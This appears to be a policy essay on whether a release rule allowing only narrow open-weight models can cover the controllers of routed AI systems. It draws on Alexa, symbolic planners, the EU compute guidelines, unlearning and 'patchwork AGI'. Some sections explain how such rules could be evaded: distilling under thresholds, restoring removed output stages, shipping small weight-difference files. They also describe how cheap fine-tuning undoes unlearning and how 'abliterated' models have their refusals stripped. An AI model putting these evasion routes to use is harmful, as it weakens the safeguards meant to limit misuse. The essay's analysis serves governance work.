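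In another of Google's examples, a user asks whether it is cold in Paris. If the description of the temperature function is only "Get the current temperature at a location", the model may not connect "cold" with temperature and may reply that it can't provide weather information. Google suggests adding a sentence to the description explaining that the function can determine whether the weather is hot or cold. The designer then supplies common sense that a larger model would already have. This works well for a few dozen functions, as long as somebody notices which connections the model misses.

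### Classifier routing in Alexa

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa is the largest test so far of a pool with a narrow controller. Amazon launched it in 2014 and let outside developers add "skills", voice apps for jobs such as ordering a taxi or finding a recipe. *Efficient Large-Scale Domain Classification with Personalized Attention* (2018) reports over 25,000 skills, with more than 100 new ones a week.

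At first, users often had to name the skill, as in "Ask AllRecipes, how can I bake an apple pie?" *A Scalable Neural Shortlisting-Reranking Approach for Large-Scale Domain Classification* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a way for Amazon to drop this requirement. A small network reads the letters and words of a request and picks the five most likely skills. Each skill's own language software then interprets the request as if it were meant for that skill. For "play Michael Jackson", a pop music skill would identify a request to play music and a singer's name. A second network compares the five interpretations, taking into account which skills the user has used in the past month and each skill's popularity.

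With 1,500 skills, the first network's top choice was right 81.5% of the time, and the right skill was among its top five 95.9% of the time. The second network raised the final accuracy to 93.8%. The test requests came from users who had named a skill, and the researchers removed the name before testing. The score measures how often the system picked the skill the user had in mind, and some of the "wrong" choices might have worked equally well. But people who name a skill already know roughly what it can do, so their requests are probably easier than average.

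A classifier can also learn to reject requests. *Joint Learning of Domain Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection with Dynamic Class Weighting* (2018) describes one that either assigned a request to one of 1,500 skills or rejected it. It was right 80.7% of the time and wrongly accepted 3.6% of the requests that belonged to no skill.

No component here needed broad knowledge. Each developer supplied the knowledge for one skill, and records of past requests showed which skill suited which wording. But developers had to anticipate what people would say. They kept long lists of exact phrases, according to *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed written from inside Amazon.

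#### Requests that needed several skills

Kim and colleagues' system picked one skill for each request and handled only the first request in a conversation. It could not split "book a table for two and get me a taxi there" between a restaurant skill and a taxi skill.

Amazon tried to fix this in 2019. In a demonstration, a user planned a night out by buying cinema tickets, reserving a table and ordering a car through three separate skills. Alexa suggested each next step and carried details such as the date from one skill to the next. Amazon's *Introducing Alexa Conversations (Preview), a New AI-Driven Approach to Natural Dialogs* (2019) says the demonstration assembled existing services "on the fly", but Voicebot's *Amazon to Roll Out Cross Skill Goal Completion* (2019) reports that Amazon had to create each scenario in advance and had no plans to let outside developers or users create their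 own. Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, told Voicebot that the company would avoid travel planning for the time being, because people stop to think about hotels and often change their minds.

The night out was therefore a fixed workflow with some flexibility in the conversation. Alexa had over 62,000 skills in the United States by then, which could be combined into about 40 trillion groups of three. Nearly all of these groups would be useless, but Amazon could write scenarios for only a tiny fraction of the useful ones.

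#### The change to language models

Amazon announced Alexa+, a version built on large language models, in February 2025. Amazon wrote that language models could now make several calls to outside services in a row. In its example, a user asks Alexa+ to book lunch at a restaurant and share the plan with a friend, and Alexa+ makes the reservation and then sends a text message. All Things Distributed gives a similar reason for the change, that the old system was still constrained by "pattern matching and intent classification".

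Alexa+ is a routed system that sends each request to one of several models, including Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Amazon groups the services Alexa+ can call into "experts", each with its own instructions. By June 2026 Alexa+ used more than 70 models, according to the podcast Automated (2026), which interviewed the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa.

Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon announced a language-model Alexa in September 2023 but missed its early 2024 target for a test version. Amazon admits that language models can be unpredictable and sometimes make things up, which is a problem for a system that controls devices in people's homes.

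Alexa's history is good evidence that a classifier with hand-written scenarios didn't scale to combined requests, since Amazon had plenty of money and engineers and still replaced it. It is much weaker evidence that the replacement had to be a general model. Amazon also had reasons unrelated to planning for adopting large language models, since it wanted more natural conversation and was competing with ChatGPT. It did not publish a comparison with a small planner trained on Alexa's skills, which would have been the relevant swap test.

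It is also unclear how many combined requests people wanted to make. According to Fortune, most users treated Alexa as "a kitchen timer and trivia machine". A short list of functions may cover most of what people want from a voice assistant, or users may have learned not to ask for more.

### Symbolic planning

A symbolic planner is a search program that can find sequences of steps nobody wrote down. It needs the current situation, a goal, and a description of each available action, including what must be true before the action and what becomes true afterwards. Programmers often write these inputs in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard format.

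For the Sintrom request, the descriptions might look like this:

| Action | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Read | a photograph | text |
| Translate | text | translated text |
| Extract | translated text | an active ingredient |
| Check | an active ingredient and a second drug | an interaction result |

The system has a photograph and the word "ibuprofen", and the goal is an interaction result. The planner can work backwards from that goal. Only Check produces the result, Check needs an ingredient, only Extract produces one, and so on back to the photograph. This gives the correct four-step plan, although the planner has no information about medicines beyond the table.

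As with TaskBench's graph, a good plan depends on accurate descriptions. If the table listed "text" as the input to Check, a planner that looks for the shortest plan would always choose the faulty two-step one.

*LLM+P* (2023) combines a planner of this kind with a language model. The language model translates an English request into PDDL, the planner solves the problem, and the language model translates the solution back into English. On a set of robot planning problems, the combination found the best possible plan for most of them, while language models alone failed to find even a workable plan for most.

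That comparison is now out of date. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) reports that prompts showing a language model how to search through possible steps produced better results than earlier methods and people on standard planning benchmarks, without an outside planner. A developer with a strong general model therefore has less reason to add a planner. But under the narrow-only tier, a planner's appeal is that it is ordinary software with no trained weights, so anybody can publish it.

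The difficult step is translating requests into PDDL, for which LLM+P used a large language model. A user who photographs a box of tablets and asks "can I have a drink with these?" wants to know whether the tablets interact with alcohol. If the translator records the goal as finding a drink, the planner will return a valid plan for the wrong goal. A small model could probably learn to translate requests for a fixed set of goals, much as TinyAgent learned to plan for 16 functions. A form with menus could replace the model, but users would then have to translate their own requests.

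A planner might also have saved Amazon some work on its night-out scenario. Given descriptions of the three skills, it could have put them in order and passed the date from one to the next. But the user said only that they wanted a night out. Working out that this meant tickets, a table and a car was the part that needed information about people.

Planners have a clear advantage when a request doesn't fit the available actions. If no action in the table involves customs rules, the goal of finding out whether Sintrom is allowed into Japan can't be written down, and the system can report this to the user. Planners are less helpful when an action runs but gives a bad result. If the extractor returns "lactose", the planner treats the step as complete because the table lists an active ingredient as the output of Extract.

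### A person as controller

The user can also do the controller's job. They could run the text reader on the photograph, paste the result into the translator, find the active ingredient and type it into the interaction checker. Every model can then be narrow and open, because the user supplies the general knowledge.

A well-known argument suggests that such an arrangement could go a long way. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observes that most studies of very advanced AI had imagined something like a single mind pursuing goals. He proposes looking instead at how people develop AI systems and what the systems do. Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop, gives the argument in steps:

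1. AI systems come from research and development, and what they do is perform tasks, which he calls services.
2. Research and development is itself a set of tasks, so AI systems can increasingly automate it.
3. Automated research and development can improve AI technology, including the tools that do the research.
4. This leads to a comprehensive range of services, including the service of developing new services.

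Drexler concludes that "automated service development is general intelligence". If users need something that no existing service does, the development services can produce a new one. The generality is in the whole collection of services and its ability to grow. He treats agents as one class of product, "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted in an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, Pablo 2022). People could therefore continue to choose the goals and which services to use.

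One objection is that the argument moves the general system instead of removing it. A service that can develop both a customs adviser and a dosage calculator must be able to do many tasks its developers didn't train it for. By most definitions that makes it general, and Drexler calls it general intelligence in his conclusion. If such a service were a single model, the narrow-only tier would not allow its weights to be open, but a company could keep it private and publish the narrow services it produced, as it could with a private teacher model and a published student model.

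Drexler's picture also faces an economic objection. Many users would pay for a system that takes a goal and needs no supervision, so developers have a reason to build one even if a collection of services could do the same work under human direction. The objection is to his picture as a forecast, and it doesn't show that a person can't be the controller.

Whether people would want the job depends on how much time it takes. Prasad's figures for the night out give a rough idea. Planning it took 42 steps when the user dealt with each skill separately and 13 when Alexa coordinated them. The figures come from Amazon's own demonstration of a new feature, so the real difference may be smaller. Longer tasks would take more time. ToolOrchestra's controller could take up to 50 turns on one request, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 25 minutes.

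Users' lack of expertise is a bigger problem, because people tend to need the assistant most on subjects where they would be worst at choosing and using specialists. The user has to find out which specialists exist, and *Efficient Large-Scale Domain Classification with Personalized Attention* notes that Alexa's users couldn't be expected to know what thousands of skills could do. The user also has to know what input each specialist needs. A traveller who asks whether Sintrom is safe with ibuprofen may well type the brand name into the checker and take the empty result to mean the combination is safe, whereas a pharmacist would look for the active ingredient on the box.

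A person makes a much better controller in their own field. A pharmacist with the same four specialists could check boxes in languages they don't read, notice that "lactose" was the wrong ingredient and handle the question about a child's dose. They could also turn their knowledge into a fixed workflow by writing down the steps for others.

### A hosted controller

The remaining design combines a hosted general controller with open specialists that users run on their own machines, as HuggingGPT allowed. It can handle a wider range of requests than the other automated designs because its controller can be as capable as the developer can afford.

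Besides logging and refusing requests, the developer can look for patterns across many of them and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. It can also correct a mistake for all users at once, such as a controller that keeps sending brand names to the interaction checker. Users of an open controller might run the faulty version for years.

The host doesn't have this power over the specialists. If it refuses a request, the user can still run the open models by hand or with a weaker controller. They could also split the request into parts that look harmless. Hosting the controller is therefore a reasonable safeguard when the danger comes from planning or combining many steps, but it does little when a single specialist is dangerous by itself.

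#### Privacy

*TinyAgent* lists several drawbacks of relying on a remote model. Sending documents, audio or video to another company can expose private information, and uploading large files takes time. The user also needs a connection, and a robot, for example, may not always have a stable one.

The system can be designed to reduce how much of the user's data the host receives. The hosted controller could plan from the sentence "the user has a photograph of a medicine box and wants to know whether they can take it with another drug". Software on the user's machine could then run the specialists, fill in the placeholders in the plan and put the result into a template. The host would not receive the photograph or the name of either drug.

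But a controller that doesn't receive results can't check them, so it would miss a search for a brand name that returned nothing. Hiding names can also make the plan worse. If the user types "Sintrom" and the software replaces it with "drug A", the controller can't tell that it is a brand name and may leave out the extraction step. It could add that step to every plan as a precaution. Users would still have to choose between an assistant that keeps their data private and one that catches more of its own errors.

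Google's launch post for FunctionGemma suggests another compromise, in which the small model handles common commands on the device and passes more complex ones to a larger model such as Gemma 3 27B. Because the larger model is general, it would have to be hosted under the narrow-only tier, and the host would see only the requests passed to it. This depends on the small model detecting requests it can't handle. FunctionGemma scored 73.7% on requests that fit no function, so it would probably fail to pass on some that it should.

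#### Independence

Users of a hosted controller also depend on its developer, who can raise the price, stop serving a country or replace the model. A hospital that had tested an assistant on a thousand medicine labels would care about a replacement, because a change to the controller could make its test results useless. With open weights, it could keep the version it had tested. The description of the *Automated* interview mentions that Alexa's customers don't care which model is working behind the scenes, which is probably true of someone setting a timer.

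### The five designs compared

| Design | Range of requests | Source of general knowledge | Can everything be open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow or closed action list | Those the designer listed | The designer, and often a large model that wrote the training examples | Yes, if the rule counts a small function-calling model as narrow |
| Classifier routing | Any single task that a skill covers | The skills' developers and records of past requests | Yes |
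| Symbolic planner | Any goal that the described actions can reach | Whoever describes the actions, and whatever translates the request | Yes, if a form or a narrow model does the translation |
| Person | Whatever the person can work out how to do with the pool | The person | Yes |
| Hosted controller | Nearly anything the pool can support | The hosted general model | No, the controller stays closed |

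Developers can combine these designs. For example, volunteers could publish workflows for thousands of requests, and a classifier like Alexa's could choose among them. Both the workflows and the classifier could be open, and each new workflow would cover a request that nobody had anticipated before.

Alexa's skills were a library of roughly this kind, and it grew unevenly. By 2018, over 50 of them could handle recipe requests. Many people ask for recipes, so developers had good reason to write another recipe skill, but few would write one for taking blood thinners through Japanese customs. A volunteer library would probably have the same gaps, and users with unusual requests would have to do the controller's work themselves or send it to a hosted model.

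## Writing a release rule that covers the controller

A hosted controller raises no question about release, because its developer never publishes the weights. For every other design, the drafter of the narrow-only tier has to decide which controllers developers may publish. That decision could depend on how much computation was used to train the controller, how many kinds of task it can do in tests, what purpose its developer declares, or what the whole system can do once somebody connects the controller to a pool.

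### Training compute

Compute is the easiest of these to check, and regulators already use it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a test for whether a model is general-purpose, which the EU's AI Act itself doesn't. A model is presumed general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The threshold is roughly the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The test includes language because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

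A model above the compute threshold isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks competently. The guidelines give the example of a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but only transcribes speech. A model below the threshold is general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it does a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

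Developers may publish the weights of general-purpose models in the EU, so this legal category is not a narrow-only tier. The Act exempts most open models from some of its documentation requirements, but their providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A drafter who borrowed the Commission's definition would be using it for a much harsher purpose, because a borderline model would face a ban instead of paperwork.

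#### The calculation for real controllers

For most language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as

6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Qwen (2025) reports training all the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. TRINITY's selector is built on the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, so its training compute is 6 × 0.6 billion × 36 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the threshold. The guidelines include the same calculation for an unnamed model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens.

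However, Qwen's model card lists only 0.44 billion of those parameters outside the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Leaving the table out gives 9.5 × 10²², just under the threshold. The guidelines are unclear about which count to use. The main text refers to the total number of parameters, but a footnote describes the same formula as giving the non-embedding compute. The higher figure is probably more accurate for this model, because the model uses the table again to score every possible next token, which adds computation. The guidelines also allow a provider's best estimate if it is accurate to within 30%, so an honest estimate for a model of this size could fall on either side of the threshold.

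The larger controllers are clearly over:

| Controller or component | Built on | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRINITY's selector | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.95 to 1.3 × 10²³ | Borderline |
| AggLM, which combines answers | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Conductor | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 × 10²³ | Yes |
| ToolOrchestra's controller | Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

(The Conductor figure assumes 18 trillion tokens, because Qwen reports that Qwen3 had twice as many as Qwen2.5. None of the figures include the later training as a controller.)

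FunctionGemma is almost certainly under. With 270 million parameters, it would have needed about 62 trillion tokens to reach 10²³.

#### Staying under the threshold

Compute is only a rough guide to ability, as the guidelines state. One of their examples is a 3.8-billion-parameter language model trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A release rule based on compute alone would allow that model and might block TRINITY's selector, which is less than a sixth of its size.

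Distillation is a more deliberate way to stay under the threshold. For models below the systemic-risk class, the guidelines count only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's own parameters, so a teacher's training doesn't count. A company could use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a private teacher and publish a student trained with 9 × 10²². Qwen already transfers skills from its larger models to its smaller ones in the last stage of training. The drafter could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but this would also block many harmless specialist models. TinyAgent, for example, learned to call its 16 functions from plans that GPT-4-Turbo generated.

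A developer might also try to avoid the language condition. TRINITY discards any text that Qwen3-0.6B generates, so its developers could argue that the selector doesn't generate language, and could remove the output stage before publishing it. But anyone who downloaded the weights could restore that stage with a few lines of code, because it reuses the embedding table that the selector needs to read requests. The condition would work better for an encoder never trained to write text.

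#### Modified models

Most of the controllers in the table are modified versions of someone else's model, which the guidelines cover with a separate rule. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For Qwen3-8B, a third of the original compute is about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which means training on another 12 trillion tokens. ToolOrchestra's few thousand synthetic tasks and Conductor's 200 updates are far below that threshold.

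*Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says the one-third rule applies only to these downstream companies and not to the original developer. The rule decides who has to do the paperwork, and it doesn't make a lightly modified model narrow. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that businesses making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened".

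A drafter who copied it into a release tier would create a large loophole. Anyone could briefly train a general model as a controller and publish the result without counting as the provider of a general model. To avoid this, the tier would have to depend on the published weights, regardless of who trained them.

### Tested breadth

The drafter could instead test the controller in unrelated subjects, such as mathematics, translation, medicine and programming, and allow its release only if it did badly at everything except controlling. This comes closest to what the tier is meant to restrict, but it is harder to write down. The European Commission decided it couldn't list every ability that makes a model general, although it may use benchmarks in future.

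Testing controllers is awkward because many of them write free text. Conductor gives each model its instructions in ordinary English, so a user could ask for a one-step plan and have Conductor put the finished answer in the instruction. A tester would have to try tricks like this. Restricting the output to a fixed list of function names would prevent them, but only while users kept the software that enforces the restriction.

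A more serious problem is that people with the weights can train a model further after it passes the test. The distilled Vicuna decomposer in *Divide-or-Conquer?* would pass as narrow, for example, but it might relearn mathematics quickly. Testers should therefore be allowed to retrain the controller before they test it. Their retraining budget would need a limit, since almost any network can learn new skills from enough data. A reasonable limit is the cost of getting the same ability from a general model that is already public. If restoring a controller's general ability costs more than that, publishing the controller gives hardly anyone a new option.

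### Narrowing a general controller

Whether any useful controller could pass such a test depends on how thoroughly developers can remove a model's other abilities. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied this in small networks with an artificial task. The networks had to work out whether the number of ones in certain positions of a row of ones and zeros was odd or even. Four simple versions of the task used four positions each, and a hard version used all sixteen.

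Of 40 networks the researchers trained on all five versions, 27 learned the hard one. None of the 40 trained on the hard version alone learned it, even after two billion examples. Some narrow skills may be practical to learn only through broader training. The researchers call their task contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a large collection of text. Controlling a routed system looks more like the hard task than like driving, because a controller has to understand requests in ordinary language, but nobody has shown this directly.

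#### Pruning

Michaud and colleagues then tried to keep one group of skills and remove another by pruning, which means deleting the neurons that matter least for the skills they wanted to keep. The two groups often shared neurons. After the researchers had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skills, a little training often brought back some of the unwanted ones, though the results varied a lot between networks.

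A different method worked better. Before pruning, the researchers trained the network further on the wanted skill with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero. They then couldn't recover the unwanted skills at any level of pruning.

They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a real language model, to specialise it in Python code. After some retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully, which suggests that the model has no separate set of Python neurons to keep. Pruning was a more efficient way to get a small Python model than distillation or training from scratch. But the researchers didn't test what else the pruned models could do, so the experiment doesn't show that they became narrow.

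#### Restoring what training removed

Most related research is on unlearning, which tries to remove one ability and keep the rest. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) reports reducing a chosen skill, such as solving math problems, by more than 80% while other abilities fell by less than 10%. Making a narrow controller requires the opposite, which is to remove nearly every ability except one.

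Unlearning also tends not to last. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) describes retraining models on material they were supposed to have forgotten. The knowledge eventually returned with every unlearning method, and the methods differed only in how fast it returned. The method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) also fails against full fine-tuning. A company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model can reapply unlearning afterwards, but this doesn't help once the weights are public.

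The most encouraging result comes from changing the original training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models of up to a billion parameters and tried to keep medical knowledge out of them by removing medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unrestricted model.

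| Method, largest model | Tokens needed | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Remove medical documents (filtering) | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Remove individual medical words | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20× |

The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at about a billion. The model with suppression also stayed worse than the filtered one on medical test questions after much longer fine-tuning, so matching the unrestricted model on medical papers didn't fully restore its medical ability.

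In absolute terms, however, the attack took very little compute. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's original training data. By the formula above, training on that many tokens takes around 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or less than a minute on one high-end GPU. An attacker would need several attempts to find good settings, but a hobbyist could still manage that.

Suppressing one subject is also easier to define than suppressing everything except control. A controller has to read requests about every subject, and the earlier examples suggest that it sometimes plans better if it knows something about them. A controller trained with Glarou and Jaggi's method might be less likely to recognise Sintrom as a brand name. Developers can probably make a controller worse at other jobs, but there is no good evidence yet that they can make a capable one so narrow that an afternoon of retraining wouldn't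 undo it.

### Declared purpose

The third option is to accept the developer's account of what the controller is for. This resembles Aguirre's definition of narrow AI, which is based on the tasks developers designed and trained a system to do. This option takes almost no work to check and would spare honest developers of small tools from expensive testing.

Used alone, it is also the easiest criterion to evade. ToolOrchestra's developers could truthfully say that they trained their controller only to coordinate other models, but they started from Qwen3-8B, and the controller probably retains most of that model's general ability. Under the AI Act's definition, a model can be general-purpose "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The Commission's examples do mention purpose, as in the case of a model trained "specifically" to transcribe speech, but they also require that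 the model can do only a narrow set of tasks competently.

A licence that allowed people to use the weights only for controlling other models wouldn't solve this. Somebody who planned to misuse the model could ignore the licence, and the developer would rarely find out. In the EU, such a licence would also stop the model from qualifying as open source under the Act, which generally requires that people be allowed to use the model for any purpose, though it permits proportionate safety restrictions.

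A declaration is more useful for holding developers accountable. The tier could require them to describe the training data and the starting model, and could penalise false statements. An inspector who read "started from Qwen3-8B" would know to test the controller for breadth.

These three criteria treat the same controllers very differently:

| Controller | Compute and language output | Tested breadth | Declared purpose |
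|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour selector with a small encoder | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| FunctionGemma | Almost certainly allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| TRINITY's selector | Borderline | Allowed as published, doubtful with its text output restored | Allowed |
| ToolOrchestra's controller | Blocked | Probably blocked | Allowed |

### Capability of the assembled system

All three criteria apply to the controller alone. A drafter worried about what people can do with an open assistant might prefer to connect the controller to a pool and test the whole system.

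The test result would depend heavily on the pool of specialists, as it did for ToolOrchestra's controller, so a developer could submit a controller with weak specialists and let users add better ones later. The drafter could prevent this by testing every controller with the same reference pool of the strongest open specialists. But then a controller that was legal at release could become illegal after someone else published a better specialist, and nobody could recall the controller by then.

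It is also hard to say who would be breaking the rule. Different people might publish the translator, the extractor, the interaction checker and the controller, and a user might be the first to run them together. If the combination is too capable, the tier has to ban one of the parts, though each might be harmless alone. The controller could be a symbolic planner or a page of ordinary code. Banning that would turn a rule about model weights into a rule about publishing software, which would be far more intrusive and probably impossible to enforce.

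This criterion makes more sense for a product that one company assembles and runs. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing groups of AI agents with explicit rules about who can act, what others can observe and which actions carry penalties. To apply rules like these, somebody has to watch the system in use. A company that hosts an assistant can do this, but nobody can do it for an assistant running on a user's own laptop.

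### The dilemma for the tier

Choosing a different criterion would not resolve the difficulty, because the tier has problems whether or not a good controller has to be a general model.

If it does, either the tier needs an exception for controllers or users have to rely on a hosted controller. An exception for ToolOrchestra's controller would in practice exempt a model very like Qwen3-8B. If future controllers started from much stronger models, the exception would cover them too.

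If the controller doesn't have to be a general model, the release rule can work exactly as written and still allow a general assistant. The controller and every specialist would be narrow. The broad information the assistant needs would be spread across the pool of specialists, so there would be no single file that the rule could block.

How bad the second outcome is depends on what the tier is for. Some supporters may mainly want to stop people from downloading one powerful model and removing its safety measures. For them, an assistant made of many limited parts could be an improvement, since each part is easier to test and none can do much alone. Aguirre prefers composite systems partly for this reason, but he also wants guaranteed control over the result, which open weights can't provide. Other supporters may want to keep general capability itself out of uncontrolled hands. The second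 outcome would defeat that purpose, and developers could bring it about without breaking any rule.

### Patchwork AGI

In the strongest version of the second outcome, narrow parts could together form artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this possibility "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that most safety work assumes AGI will arrive as a single model, when it might first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it.

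Their example is a financial report. One agent takes the request and passes parts of it to three others. The second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts the figures, and the fourth runs code to analyse trends. The first agent then writes the summary. None of the agents could have produced the report alone.

The argument that such networks would grow is mainly economic. A top general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will choose cheaper specialists that are good enough and pay for software to coordinate them. Standard protocols that let agents find and call each other make this easier. General ability could build up slowly as people add agents, or jump when somebody introduces a better controller. Tomašev and colleagues also think it might emerge without a central controller, if agents find and hire each other directly, in which case a rule aimed at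 controllers would not apply.

They suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve tasks none of their members can solve, across enough different subjects. They admit there may be no clear moment when a network becomes an AGI. That would be a problem for a release tier, which requires a yes-or-no decision before each publication.

Patchwork AGI is a hypothesis. The paper presents no experiment in which it happens, and Tomašev and colleagues say that their framework is for future large networks, not today's. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They describe single models as patchy and unable to complete long tasks, and say that most could only complete software tasks of under three hours. The best models have since gone well beyond that. Faster progress in single models gives us less reason to expect a network to reach AGI first.

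The hypothesis also doesn't quite describe what the tier would allow. The hypothesis only requires its agents to fall short of AGI, so many could be general language models with different tools and instructions, or even copies of one model. A network of these could much more plausibly be an AGI than a network of translators, text readers and drug checkers. A strict narrow-only tier would keep the general agents out of the open pool, except for those already public.

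So far, nobody has built anything close to a general assistant from narrow models alone, and the routed systems with the best results all had general models in the pool. The second branch of the dilemma is therefore a reason to keep measuring what open systems can do, but not yet to conclude that the tier would fail.

### General models that are already public

A new tier would also come late, because many models can already be downloaded. All the Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, are available under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute them. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) lists many other downloadable models, including GLM-5.3 and MiniMax-M2.7. It also lists a version of Llama 3 8B labelled "abliterated", which usually means that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse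 requests.

Withdrawing the originals wouldn't achieve much. Mungert's *Qwen3-0.6B-GGUF*, on Hugging Face, is a converted copy of TRINITY's base model with instructions for running it on a user's own computer. A regulator could ask the site to remove both versions, but the site couldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

The EU's rules can apply to older models because they mostly require documents, such as a copyright policy, that a developer can write after release. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies with general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A ban on release could not be applied to older models in this way, because they have already been released.

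Old models also give new controllers a way around the tier. TRINITY's training changed or added only 19,456 numbers. Its developers could publish just those numbers, in a file smaller than a typical photograph, for users to add to a copy of Qwen3-0.6B they already had. The file can't do anything by itself, so it would pass any test of breadth. For larger changes, developers already use fine-tuning methods that store the difference from the original model in a separate file. Unless the tier also bans these files, controllers built on existing models will keep improving.

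In practice, the drafter might as well accept an exception for controllers that are no more capable, after retraining, than general models already available. It would add very little risk, since anyone can already download such a model. It would also make the first branch of the dilemma much less severe, because open assistants could have a general controller at roughly the current level. The exception should stay fixed at that level. If it followed the best open model in the world, a single release from a country without the tier would raise the limit for everybody.

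### What the tier could still limit

The best defense of the tier is that it could limit how capable open assistants become, which could be worthwhile even if it didn't prevent them. If developers stopped publishing new general models, people building open assistants would have to choose controllers from those available today, while hosted controllers continued to improve. The gap would probably matter most for long tasks and unfamiliar requests, where a controller's broad ability seems most useful and misuse might be hardest to foresee.

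The limit would also apply to the models in the pool. In the ToolOrchestra experiments, much of the system's score came from the strong general models it could call, and a future open system could not call an open successor to them. Specialist models could keep improving, but they wouldn't fill in the gaps in a vague instruction or catch an error outside their field.

Tomašev and colleagues offer this reply some indirect support. They expect general ability to emerge later in networks where connecting agents is costly and difficult. A tier that forced open developers to build every ability separately would add to that difficulty. The resulting delay would have some value if regulators and safety researchers used the time well.

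This reply has two main weaknesses. First, the limit would not be fixed, because people keep finding ways to get more from the same weights, as in the *GVS5H* experiments. A tier introduced now might therefore keep open assistants behind hosted ones without stopping them from improving.

The other is that the tier works only where governments enforce it. A rule in Europe or the United States wouldn't stop Qwen's Chinese developer from publishing its next model. It could stop local companies from building products on that model, which would reduce its number of users. Somebody determined to misuse a general model would still download it, but a hospital that wanted a private assistant for reading medicine labels would obey the law and not have one.
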